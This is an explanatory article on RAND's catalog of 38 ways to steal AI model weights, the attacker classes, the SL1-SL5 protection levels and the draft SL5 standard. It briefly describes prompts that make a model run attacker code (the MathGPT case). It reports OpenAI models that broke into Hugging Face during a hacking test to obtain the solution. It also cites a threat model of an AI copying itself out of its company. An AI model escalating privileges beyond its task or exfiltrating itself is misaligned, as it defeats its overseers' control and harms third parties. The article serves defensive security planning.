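# Catalogs of the ways AI model weights can be stolen, and the security requirements built on them

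## Model weights, attackers and protection levels

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns during training, which hold its abilities. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, produces each answer by running the user's text through billions of these numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Security researchers have therefore listed ways to steal model weights and built graded security requirements on those lists. The main list comes from RAND, a nonprofit American research organization. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) names 38 ways to steal weights, rates how feasible each is for five classes of attacker, and describes five corresponding levels of protection.

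### Why a stolen copy is valuable

Training a leading model takes scarce chips, large datasets and engineering skill, and the weights are the product of that investment. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. In 2024, it estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words. At that rate, the reported cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These prices are dated, but running a model still costs far less than training one, so a thief who steals the weights avoids the larger expense. Apart from computing power, the thief needs only the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, and RAND notes that an attacker might infer this from the weights themselves.

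A thief also escapes the developer's control. When customers use a model over the internet, the developer can monitor their requests, filter the answers and close accounts, but it can do none of this with a copy on someone else's machines. Developers also often train limits on content and use into the weights, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out. A stolen copy includes these limits, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that thieves could remove them. A state may want to steal a model as much to catch up with a rival as to use it, since the theft could wipe out years of the rival's technological lead.

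The large size of model weights helps defenders. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes of storage, and a two-terabyte file takes almost two days to send over a connection of 100 megabits per second, or about six months at one megabit per second. A defender who monitors outgoing traffic, or physically caps it, therefore has a chance to catch a theft in progress. These measures don't protect the architecture, because an engineer can memorize it. This is one reason RAND chose to concentrate on weights. Another is that most people who work with a model don't need to read or copy the whole file, so a company can give them an interface for using the weights without copying them.

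Large amounts of data are harder to steal, but a determined group can still take them. In 2026 hackers allegedly took about four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. Developers also cannot just keep their models offline, since most earn money by making them available online.

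The catalogs and security requirements concern models whose weights a company wants to keep private. Once a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, guarding a particular copy serves no purpose.

### The vocabulary of theft

An attack vector is a single method that brings an attacker closer to reaching, reading or copying the weights, such as finding a forgotten backup copy on a poorly guarded server. One vector is seldom enough to complete a theft. An attacker might trick an employee into giving up a password, use it to gain wider access to the company's network, and then find the backup. RAND counts a vector as successful if it contributes directly to the theft, even if the attacker also needs other vectors.

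Some vectors exploit software flaws or exposed credentials. A zero-day is a flaw that the vendor and the wider security community do not yet know about, so no fix exists. Attackers reportedly exploited Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL, for months before its public disclosure in 2014. A credential is a password, key, token or cookie that proves a user's or program's identity to a system. If an engineer leaves an access key in a public code file, anyone who finds it can log in as that engineer.

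Other attacks go around the target's own defenses. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker compromises something the target buys, installs or relies on. In the recent Mercor breach, one hacking group compromised LiteLLM, an open-source tool that Mercor used, and according to Tom's Hardware a second group, Lapsus$, used that opening to reach Mercor. Human intelligence means gaining access by recruiting, deceiving, pressuring or planting people, as when a foreign intelligence service gets its own agent hired as a research engineer. A side channel is information that leaks from a machine's physical behavior. For example, a chip's power use may vary with the secret key it is processing, so someone who measures the power use may be able to work out the key.

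### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attacks by operational capacity (OC). The scale runs from an amateur's weekend effort to the most important projects of a major intelligence service. The figures below are upper limits for one operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | $1,000 | No attack infrastructure and no access to the target |
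| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure; no access to the target |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Syndicate: major attack infrastructure, no access. Insider: far fewer resources, significant access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence and physical operations | One year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and interception of communications |
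| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The classes describe operations, so one actor can appear in several. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the few operations that the most capable states prioritize most. A skilled criminal group that sends the same crude attack to thousands of targets belongs near the bottom of the scale for that attack. Each class includes the capacities of the classes below it, and RAND treats the boundaries as thresholds on a continuum.

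The budgets cover spending on one operation and leave out what the attacker already owns. This omission matters little for an amateur but a great deal for a state, which may have paid for a zero-day years earlier and can reuse it at almost no extra cost. A company that asks what it would cost to break in from scratch will therefore underestimate its strongest opponents.

OC3 includes both criminal syndicates, which have money and tools but start outside the organization, and insiders, who may have neither but already have access. RAND groups these dissimilar attackers because a robust defense against either takes a comparable level of investment, even though the measures overlap only in part. A company that plans only for OC2 therefore leaves out insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system protected at that level.

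### Five levels of protection

The security levels, SL1 to SL5, are numbered according to the attackers they are meant to stop. A system at SL1 can likely thwart amateur attempts, at SL2 most professional opportunistic efforts, at SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and at SL4 most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. RAND's wording for SL5 is weaker, requiring only that one could "plausibly" claim that the system thwarts most top-priority operations by the top institutions.

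The weaker wording reflects how far off the goal was. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that no one could protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers. It thought some of the missing measures might take around five years to develop and implement. The SL5 Task Force was formed to close this gap, and its statement of aims, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, also rates current best practice at AI companies below SL5.

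A security level is thus a claim about results. For each level, RAND also gives a benchmark, a list of the measures it estimates are the minimum needed to achieve the result. The definitions do not specify what probability counts as "likely". RAND also does not decide which models need which level. That depends on what a model can do, whether its abilities threaten national security, and whether comparable abilities are already available elsewhere.

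### How the lists came about

RAND published an interim report in 2023 and the full one in May 2024. By then, AI companies had begun to publish policies that tied safety measures to their models' abilities, beginning with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that December. These policies often defined a level of risk by the kind of attacker a model should withstand, but in RAND's view they did not yet contain concrete security plans. Companies and governments had no common way to tell what a given set of measures would stop, and RAND tried to supply one with its list of attack vectors, attacker classes and security levels.

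The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that began in March 2025, brings together security staff from AI companies, data center operators and government specialists. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is dated March 2026 and was published in May. The draft uses the same scale and repeats RAND's figures for OC5 (1,000 people, years of work, up to $1 billion), but it is meant to keep models unaltered and usable as well as secret. It concentrates on measures that AI companies must plan years ahead, such as secure buildings and specialized chips, so that they could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

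RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) applies the same method to the techniques and design know-how behind strong models, and identifies 44 vectors. It keeps the 2024 definitions of the attacker classes and security levels. The figures in the table above are therefore still in use, although RAND drew them up before AI systems could do much of a hacker's work.

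### The missing cases

Catalogs of ways to steal model weights can be checked against almost no known thefts. Bengio and colleagues, whose report draws on more than 100 experts and on nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though they note reports of other breaches.

RAND counts one earlier leak, and arguably a second, in which a developer permanently lost control of a leading model. It cites press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Those reports describe leaks, so they do not contradict the later finding, but they show that a developer can lose its weights without a sophisticated attack.

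The best-known breaches of 2026 resemble weight theft but are not examples of it. Unauthorized users reached Claude Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model, with the help of information from the Mercor breach. They gained access to the model, which a developer can cut off, but did not get a copy of its weights, which a developer could not take back. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The models were working on an internal test of hacking ability, with their safeguards deliberately reduced, and were trying to get the test's solution, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The AI agent gained higher privileges and moved through internal systems, as a weight thief would also need to do.

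The lack of publicly reported thefts is hard to interpret. Defenses may have held, capable attackers may have had better things to steal, or victims may not have noticed or disclosed thefts. The last possibility should be taken seriously because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the public never learned of the vast majority of attacks they knew of by highly resourced states. If they are right, counting known cases would understate attacks by the strongest attackers the most. But the same secrecy makes it hard for an outsider to show that a particular warning is exaggerated.

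The case for each vector therefore rests on indirect evidence. Expert judgement covers the whole list, including methods that states keep secret, but readers cannot check the basis for it. Incident records and court and espionage cases show which methods worked against other valuable targets, but not whether they would work against a closely watched file of several terabytes. Contracts, laws and government orders show who can obtain access without breaking in. The market for zero-days and public disclosures of them give some idea of how scarce such flaws are and who can afford them. Laboratory experiments can show whether a technique recovers any of a model's weights, though usually on a smaller model or under easier conditions than a thief would face. Tests of AI hacking ability are relevant to the attacker classes themselves, because one person with a capable AI agent may no longer need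 the ten professionals and several months that RAND allotted to OC3.

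## The 38 ways of stealing weights and how they are grouped

RAND (2024) sorts its 38 attack vectors into nine categories. The attacks range from guessing a weak password to sending soldiers into a data center. Security specialists will already know most of them, and RAND included these for readers outside the field. But it found that some senior specialists had never heard of certain methods, especially those of well-funded states, or had assumed they were impossible. The table lists all 38, with some names shortened. The "machine learning stack" is the software and hardware that developers use to train and run models.

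| Category | Attack vector | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| **Running unauthorized code** | Vulnerabilities for which a patch exists | Using a known flaw on machines whose owner has not installed the fix |
| | Reported but not fully patched vulnerabilities | Using a known flaw for which the vendor has no fix yet, or only a partial one |
| | Individual zero-days | Finding or buying a flaw that the vendor does not know about |
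| | Direct access to zero-days at scale | Drawing on a large stock of such flaws, as a state can if researchers must report them to it |
| **Compromising existing credentials** | Social engineering | Tricking employees into giving up a password or approving a login |
| | Password brute-forcing and cracking | Guessing passwords automatically, often starting with common or leaked ones |
| | Exposed credentials | Picking up keys or passwords left in public code, documents or badly designed systems |
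| | Expanding illegitimate access | Using a first foothold to obtain credentials with wider powers |
| **Undermining the access control system itself** | Encryption or authentication vulnerabilities | Breaking the scheme that encrypts data or checks identities |
| | Intentional backdoors | Planting a hidden weakness in a security algorithm, protocol or product |
| | Code vulnerabilities | Exploiting programming errors in the software that grants or refuses access |
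| | Secret material that undermines a protocol | Obtaining a master secret, often a third party's, such as the key that an authority uses to vouch for websites |
| **Bypassing the primary security system altogether** | Incorrect configuration or policy implementation | Getting in through a wrong setting or an unenforced rule, such as a database with no password |
| | Additional, less secure copies | Taking a backup or a researcher's copy instead of the guarded original |
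| | Alternative, less secure access schemes | Entering by a neglected route, such as password recovery or an emergency login |
| **AI-specific attack vectors** | Existing vulnerabilities in the machine learning stack | Exploiting flaws in AI software and chips |
| | Intentional machine learning supply chain compromise | Tampering with AI tools, chips, data labels or models before the developer uses them |
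| | Prompt-triggered code execution | Wording a request so that a model able to run code runs the attacker's |
| | Model extraction | Inferring the weights from a model's answers |
| | Model distillation | Training a new model to imitate those answers |
| **Nontrivial access to data or networks** | Digital access to air-gapped networks | Getting code into, or data out of, a network with no outside connection |
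| | Side-channel attacks | Reading secrets from a machine's power use, timing, sound or radio emissions |
| | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | Listening to conversations or tapping cables |
| **Unauthorized physical access to systems** | Direct physical access to sensitive systems | Reaching a server in person, for example disguised as a cleaner |
| | Malicious placement of portable devices | Leaving a doctored USB stick or cable for an employee to plug in |
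| | Physical access to devices in other locations | Reaching a laptop or phone in a home, hotel or airport |
| | Evasion of physical access control systems | Defeating digital locks, cameras or alarms |
| | Penetration of physical hardware security | Opening or disturbing a tamper-resistant device to get at the data inside |
| | Armed break-in | Sending in trained people who may use violence |
| | Military takeover | Seizing the facility with soldiers |
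| **Supply chain attacks** | Services and equipment the organization uses | Compromising outside products, from chips and office software to air conditioning |
| | Code and infrastructure in the codebase | Corrupting outside code that the developer builds into its own |
| | Vendors with access to information | Compromising a contractor that holds the developer's data or can enter its systems |
| **Human intelligence** | Bribes and cooperation | Paying or persuading employees, who may not know whom they are helping |
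| | Extortion | Threatening employees or their families |
| | Candidate placement | Preparing an agent to get hired |
| | Organizational leverage attacks | Using investments, grants or legal pressure to make the organization give access |
| | Organizationally approved access | Gaining access with the consent of the organization's leaders, often in secret |

RAND assumes that there are attack vectors beyond the 38 it lists, particularly ones available to states, and expects new ones to appear.

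### How an attack vector got onto the list

RAND collected candidate attack vectors from published sources and interviews with experts. It included a vector if it found evidence that somebody had used it successfully against a real digital system. Without such evidence, a vector could still qualify if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was "nascent but likely". Several of the AI-specific vectors qualified this way. A vector could also qualify if several experts testified to real uses that were not public, and a small number of advanced state techniques were included on that basis.

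One real case is enough to put a method on the list, whatever the target and however rare the method. This low bar suits a checklist. Military takeover is included because soldiers broke into data centers across Myanmar on the day of the 2021 coup and held employees at gunpoint if they resisted. The case shows that an army can seize a data center, but not that one is likely to do so to steal an AI model. RAND deals with likelihood separately, in its feasibility scores.

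RAND doesn't say which inclusion rule each vector met, so readers have to judge from the examples in its appendix, which vary a good deal in strength. For phishing, exposed passwords and compromised suppliers, it cites many breaches. For attacks on tamper-resistant hardware, it lists techniques, such as freezing memory chips to preserve their data or firing a laser at a transistor, but names no theft that used them. Its example of organizationally approved access is Carnivore, a tool the FBI used around 2000 to monitor internet use under court authorization. This is only loosely analogous to a company's leaders secretly selling access to a model.

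RAND acknowledges that the five AI-specific vectors are the least documented. Of these, deliberate compromise of the AI supply chain is the best documented. In December 2022, attackers inserted a malicious package into a prerelease version of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models, and stole sensitive data from infected machines. Attackers also exploited flaws in Ray, a framework that many leading AI companies use, to access data and steal computing power for mining cryptocurrency.

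For existing flaws in AI software and chips, RAND mostly cites researchers' discoveries. One of these, LeftoverLocals, let a malicious program read private data from a graphics chip's memory, possibly including weights. RAND also warns that a model's output could cause another program to run an attacker's code, and it supports this with an analogy to Apache Struts, a tool for building websites. A flaw in how Struts handled error messages, discovered in 2017, let attackers run commands. A closer precedent is MathGPT, an application that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to turn users' questions into computer code. By wording questions carefully, an attacker got it to produce code that exposed the application's internal settings.

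The evidence for model extraction was partial. Researchers had recovered one component of several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access, and a Microsoft testing tool could extract weights by querying a model, but RAND cites no case of anyone rebuilding a large commercial model in full. RAND therefore adds an analogy with COMP-128-1, an algorithm that mobile phone networks used to authenticate subscribers. An attacker could work out its secret key by running the algorithm repeatedly. That key is tiny compared with billions of weights, so the analogy leaves open whether anyone could collect enough answers to reconstruct a large model. For distillation, RAND cites the same Microsoft tool and academic work showing that a copy can closely reproduce a model's behavior.

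RAND argues that the lack of real cases should not reassure anyone, because a young field probably has weaker security than an older one. This argument is persuasive for software flaws, which researchers kept finding, but less so for extraction, because the number of weights is an obstacle even when defenses are immature.

### Categories that overlap

RAND says it divided the vectors into categories mainly for readability. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who reused the nine categories in 2026, explain that the grouping follows several principles. Some categories are based on the target, such as the access control system, and others on the method, such as human intelligence. "Nontrivial access to data or networks" is based on the kind of access an attack requires. Since every attack involves all three, many fit in more than one category.

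The category of running unauthorized code overlaps most with the others, because attackers run such code to steal credentials, corrupt a supplier's product or disable access controls. RAND notes that hacking a digital door lock is much like hacking a server, but it lists the lock under physical access. Flaws in AI software could also be grouped with other software flaws. RAND says the entire physical category could count as part of "nontrivial access".

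Intentional backdoors and supply-chain attacks are especially hard to separate. RAND uses the backdoor entry for weaknesses planted in encryption and access control, and the supply-chain category for attacks that give access to systems and networks, usually to run code. But one of its examples, Operation Rubicon, fits both. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened the encryption of the devices it sold, so the backdoor reached victims through a supplier they trusted.

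The entries also differ in breadth. Social engineering covers both mass phishing emails and deceptions tailored to a single executive, and "services and equipment" covers nearly everything a company buys. Zero-days, however, get two entries because the number an attacker has affects whether defenses work. Monitoring software and a few layers of protection may stop an attacker who has two zero-days, but an attacker with 50 may get through all of them.

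These overlaps make the list poorly suited to counting risks. The total of 38 depends on how RAND chose to divide the attacks. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the list to research insights, they added an entry for seduction and removed the separate entry for password cracking. Physical attacks aren't necessarily the greater danger just because the list has seven physical vectors and only three supply-chain ones. Sorting past breaches by vector would also count some of them more than once. In the 2013 breach of the retailer Target, for instance, attackers compromised a heating and ventilation contractor and used its access to reach customers' data. RAND cites the case as both a supply-chain attack and an expansion of illegitimate access.

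Overlap does less harm when the purpose is to prompt defenses, and it can even help. The same people seldom choose a company's door locks and update its servers, so if digital locks appeared only under software flaws, the facilities staff might never check them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built this purpose into their criteria for including a vector. They asked whether it was feasible, whether it directly helped an attacker, whether it required different security measures from the others, and whether security professionals could clearly tell it apart. Two vectors that share a technique can both qualify if they call for different defenses. The 2024 rules included no such condition.

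A company would still be wrong to buy one safeguard per entry. Some measures work against many vectors. Thiergart and colleagues, for example, propose a physical limit on how fast data can leave the isolated systems that hold the weights. The limit should slow a thief on the network whether the break-in began with a phishing email or a bribe, though it would not stop someone from carrying the drives out of the building. An attacker can also get around strong defenses through a single neglected vector. RAND's example is a system that is secure except for a poorly protected spare copy of the weights.

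### Stuxnet under six entries

Stuxnet, a malicious program that set back Iran's nuclear program from 2007 onward, shows how many entries one attack can involve. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) analyzed the code for the security company Symantec in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* and concluded that its makers wanted to reprogram industrial controllers and hide the changes from the equipment's operators. The target was the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where the control computers had no internet connection.

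Much of what the public knows about how Stuxnet got into Natanz comes from journalists' intelligence sources. *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* (Zetter and Modderkolk, 2019) reports that the CIA and Israel's Mossad asked the Dutch intelligence service for help in 2004. The Dutch had already recruited an Iranian engineer, who entered Natanz by posing as a mechanic for a front company. RAND cites Stuxnet under the first three entries below. The other three also fit what is known about the operation.

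| Category | Entry | What the attackers did |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | Individual zero-days | Used at least four zero-days |
| Unauthorized physical access | Direct physical access to sensitive systems | Reportedly had a mechanic plug in a USB device at the plant |
| Supply chain attacks | Vendors with access to information | Reportedly set up front companies to get the mechanic inside, and attacked five vendors |
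| Nontrivial access | Digital access to air-gapped networks | Used USB devices to carry the program into an isolated network |
| Human intelligence | Bribes and cooperation | Reportedly worked through a recruited engineer |
| Undermining access control | Secret material that undermines a protocol | Made the program's files look trustworthy by signing them with two companies' compromised digital certificates |

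Some details are uncertain. RAND says the mechanic plugged the device either directly into the control systems or into an engineer's machine, while Dark Reading's *Iranian 'Mole' Carried Stuxnet to Iranian Nuclear Facility* says the recruited engineer installed the program on the plant's systems. Both rely on Zetter and Modderkolk's report for Yahoo News, so neither confirms it independently.

Four of the six rows describe a single act, in which a recruited man from a front company carried a USB device into an isolated plant. They should count once in a tally of attacks, but they give a defender reason to supervise visitors, investigate contractors, block unapproved USB devices and watch for signs of recruitment. Installing software updates promptly would not have stopped the zero-days.

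Stuxnet shows that a determined state can reach an isolated computer, but it provides little evidence about whether a state could steal model weights from one unnoticed. The attackers wanted to sabotage equipment, so they only had to get a small program in, whereas a weight thief would also have to get terabytes of data out.

### The six classes in the SL5 standard

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues lists only six broad classes of attack: insiders, supply-chain compromise, physical intrusion, network exploitation, side channels and adversarial inputs (data or requests crafted to compromise an AI system).

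"Network exploitation" roughly covers RAND's first four categories, which contain 15 of its 38 vectors. The standard gives side channels their own class, though they are a single entry in RAND's list. This emphasis fits the standard, which addresses only the most capable attackers and calls for buildings and equipment racks shielded against leaking signals.

The standard is also broader than RAND's list in places. RAND includes malicious prompts only if they make a model run code, and leaves out poisoned training data because poisoning is less likely to be part of a theft. Thiergart and colleagues, who also want to prevent sabotage, would isolate all outside data until software and human reviewers had screened it for poisoning and other attacks. They admit that nobody can yet reliably detect such content from a sophisticated attacker. They also define insiders more broadly, to include an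 AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. The draft standard has no measures specifically against such a model, although many of its defenses against states would also apply.

Other entries in RAND's list, such as access that a company's own leaders approve and model distillation, don't clearly fit any of the six classes. The standard does protect a model's outputs, though, because rivals could use them to imitate the model.

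The six classes only define the draft's scope. Its detailed requirements come later, under headings such as access control, personnel security and supply chain risk management, which come from a US government catalog of security controls. RAND's longer list, despite its overlaps, is more useful for a security team looking for gaps, because a heading such as "network exploitation" would not remind anyone to look for a forgotten backup.

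## Expert judgement: which attackers can use which route

RAND's list contains 38 attack vectors that somebody has used or that experts expect somebody to use. To estimate whether a lone hacker could use each one to steal model weights, or only a major intelligence service, RAND consulted experts and scored every vector from 1 to 5 for each of five attacker classes.

### How the experts rated the attacks

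RAND interviewed 32 experts. Eight were senior information security staff at leading AI companies, and six held other senior posts at such companies. Six were government national security staff who specialized in information security, and six were prominent figures in the information security industry. Four were independent AI experts who had worked at leading AI organizations, and two specialized in insider threats. (The report's conclusion gives the total as 31.)

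More than half of the group, 18 people, therefore worked or had worked at a leading AI organization. They knew the kind of systems a thief would have to get through. Fewer were in a position to know what the strongest attackers can do. Only six were national security officials, although some of the others may have served in government earlier.

The first interviews were informal, and interviewers varied the wording and chose questions to suit each person. According to the questions RAND published, they asked which attacks AI companies should prepare for, which ones those companies underrated, and whether the experts knew of public examples. They also asked whom else to talk to, which is a good way to find specialists but can gather people who think alike.

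Experts first gave their own estimates of the scores. RAND then showed them tentative scores and asked for corrections, and finally held in-person workshops where they could argue with one another. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to start with the scores they thought were wrong. This saved the experts time, but an expert who left a score alone may have agreed with it, known nothing about the subject, or run out of time. Experts who saw a tentative 3 may also have stayed closer to 3 than they would have without seeing it. RAND doesn't report how many experts rated each vector.

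Some experts gave ranges or verbal comments instead of numbers, so RAND could not calculate a true average. It describes each final score as a conceptual "center of mass" of the opinions it heard. Another team with the same notes might have chosen somewhat different scores.

RAND also disregarded opinions that the evidence directly contradicted, such as a claim that an attack was infeasible for criminals when several criminal groups had already carried it out. The rule is reasonable, but in practice it mostly raises scores, because one public case can refute a claim that an attack is impossible, while hardly any public evidence could refute a claim that a state can do something in secret.

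### What a score means

A score of 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, 3 means 40 to 60 percent, 4 means 60 to 80 percent, and 5 means more than 80 percent. RAND gave the experts definitions so that they would all estimate the same thing, and the scores are easy to misread without those definitions.

The probability applies to a single operation against an average technology company at SL1. A company at this level has only widely available protections, such as multifactor authentication, commercial network security products and basic staff training. If a vector consists of defeating a particular defense, such as a tamper-resistant device, RAND assumes the target has that defense.

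An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if it doesn't steal them. A flaw that only lets an attacker run code on a random company device with no useful permissions doesn't count.

The estimate also combines whether the weakness exists at the target, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would go ahead despite the cost and risk. A low score can therefore mean that the attacker couldn't carry out the attack or that it wouldn't choose to. Military takeover scores only 2 for OC5, the most capable class of attacker. A major power's army could surely overrun a data center, so the low score probably reflects doubt that a state would order it to. That doubt could disappear in a war, but RAND doesn't break its scores down, so readers can't tell how much a score depends on political restraint.

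It is not entirely clear whose chances the scores describe. RAND defines a score as representing the actor in the class who is most capable of that attack, but a note under the score table refers to "a single arbitrary actor". The difference is large for OC3, which includes both criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. OC3 scores 4 for finding and exploiting individual zero-days, which is plausible for the best hacking group in the class but not for an employee picked at random. The first definition therefore fits the table better.

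For these reasons, a score is not the probability that an attacker will steal a leading company's weights. If a theft took three steps, each with an independent 70 percent chance of success, the attacker would complete all three only about a third of the time. Defenses better than SL1 would lower the odds further.

Repeated attempts, by contrast, raise an attacker's chance of success, as RAND points out. It calls vectors with a score of 1 "likely infeasible", but that score covers chances of up to 20 percent. If an attack had a 10 percent chance each time, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 65 percent of the time. Attempts on the same company aren't independent, because a defense that stops one may well stop the next. Still, a score of 1 is little reassurance against an attacker who can keep trying. The cutoff between 1 and 2 matters most, because RAND uses it to decide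 which attackers each security level must defend against.

### Which attacks need a state

The table gives 13 of the 38 rows in RAND's assessment, roughly from the easiest attacks to the hardest.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Expanding illegitimate access | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Malicious placement of portable devices | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
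| Incorrect configuration or policy implementation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Outside code built into the developer's own | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Direct access to zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Digital access to air-gapped networks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Candidate placement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Model extraction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
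| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Amateurs score 3 on only three vectors: social engineering, known flaws that the target hasn't patched, and exposed credentials. All three depend on somebody at the target making a mistake. Amateurs score above 1 on 10 of the 38 vectors, and opportunistic professionals on 15. The number nearly doubles to 29 for OC3, the first category to include organized crime and insiders, then rises to 37 for OC4 and 38 for OC5. The scores for bribery and extortion both rise from 1 to 4 at OC3.

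Scores can only stay level or rise from left to right, because each class includes the capacities of the classes below it. The experts judged where the scores rise and how steeply. Incorrect configuration rises only from 2 to 3, probably because an attacker with more money still can't exploit a mistake the target hasn't made. Candidate placement rises from 1 for OC3 to 5 for OC5. Preparing an agent to get hired takes patience and trained people, which a top intelligence service has and a criminal group usually lacks.

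Nine vectors score 1 for the three weaker attacker classes and more than 1 for at least one of the two stronger ones. They are the last four in the table, plus planting backdoors in access control products, evading physical access controls, penetrating hardware security, armed break-ins, and using organizational leverage such as investments or legal pressure. RAND counts eight such vectors in its main text, but in its summary it describes "about a dozen" as likely infeasible for anyone but states. RAND doesn't list either set, so the table is the better guide.

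In their talk *The AI Security Landscape*, Dan Lahav of the security company Pattern Labs and Sella Nevo of RAND, who helped write the report, gave examples from across this range. Almost anyone can leave USB sticks in a company's parking lot and wait for an employee to plug one in, they said, and anyone can buy a $180 USB cable that takes over the computer it is connected to. Breaking into a hotel room to reach a laptop takes somewhat more skill, and a military takeover is possible only for attackers with armed forces.

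Amateurs get only a 2 for placing malicious devices, which means a 20 to 40 percent chance of success. That is lower than the parking lot story suggests, but the two are compatible. The attack is easy to try, but it is unlikely to get anyone closer to the weights, because a stick may end up in the trash or in the computer of someone with no useful access.

RAND marks seven vectors as ones whose nature could change very rapidly: all five AI-specific ones, social engineering, and password guessing. The scores describe only what was feasible in 2024.

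### The 2026 ratings for research insights

When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the list to the know-how behind AI models, they ran a second round of ratings with a smaller group. Twenty experts contributed to a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten in person and ten in their own time. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. The participants included four security engineers, four security leaders, three specialists in human intelligence attacks and three in hardware security, but only one AI researcher.

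Two weeks before the workshop, participants received homework in which they answered yes or no on whether an attack was feasible and whether a defender could mitigate it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. They then compared the perceived strength of the attackers and the defenses to find security levels that were too weak or too strict.

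The researchers describe this as an adapted version of the 2024 method, but the scores probably measure something different. They don't explain how they converted the experts' answers into scores. If the score reflects the share of experts who answered yes, a 5 means that nearly all of them thought the attack was feasible, however likely it was to succeed. For example, if all 20 experts believed that an attack had a 30 percent chance of success and called that feasible, it would get a 5 in the 2026 exercise but a 2 on the 2024 scale.

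This makes the most striking difference between the two exercises hard to interpret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that participants rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. In 2024, all five human intelligence vectors scored 1 for amateurs and opportunistic professionals.

Part of the change must come from what the attacker wants. A researcher can give away a valuable idea in a casual conversation at a conference, but can't give away terabytes of weights that way. So the 2026 list has new entries for drawing insights out of people and for risks from former employees. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give exposed credentials, wrong settings, former employees, social engineering and compromised software suppliers as examples of attacks open to everyone. Their examples don't include bribery or extortion, so it is unclear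 whether the participants really thought that an amateur could bribe or blackmail an AI researcher.

The full scores would settle this, but they don't appear to be in the report. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues direct readers to Appendix D for them. That appendix explains how to divide insights into separate compartments, and the list of tables includes no table of scores. Readers therefore have only the researchers' summary of the 2026 judgements, although they can check the 2024 judgements row by row.

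The second exercise is also not an independent test of the first, because Nevo and Henry Alexander Bradley worked on both reports and the participants in 2026 used the attacker classes from 2024.

### Where the experts disagreed

In 2024, RAND found that the experts mostly agreed about the four categories of ordinary digital intrusion, which cover unauthorized code, stolen credentials, and breaking or bypassing access controls. These categories contain 15 of the 38 vectors. Opinions varied widely on physical access, supply chains, human intelligence, and nontrivial access to data or networks, which contain another 18. In all categories, the experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 attackers than about OC4 and OC5 attackers. They increasingly agreed that insiders were a serious risk.

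Readers can therefore trust the scores for a criminal who breaks in over the internet more than those for a state that uses bribery, listening devices or physical break-ins. The table doesn't show this difference because it gives no ranges. For example, direct access to zero-days at scale was one of the two most disputed vectors, although the experts mostly agreed on the rest of its category. Its scores of 1-1-2-4-5 appear in the table with no more sign of uncertainty than those for social engineering.

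The other disputed route was side-channel attacks. Experts may have disagreed partly because they read the question differently. Many think it is infeasible to leak a full set of weights through a side channel, which carries very little data. But under RAND's definition, an attacker also succeeds by recovering a short key that unlocks the weights. An expert thinking of leaking the full weights would give a much lower score than one thinking of recovering a key.

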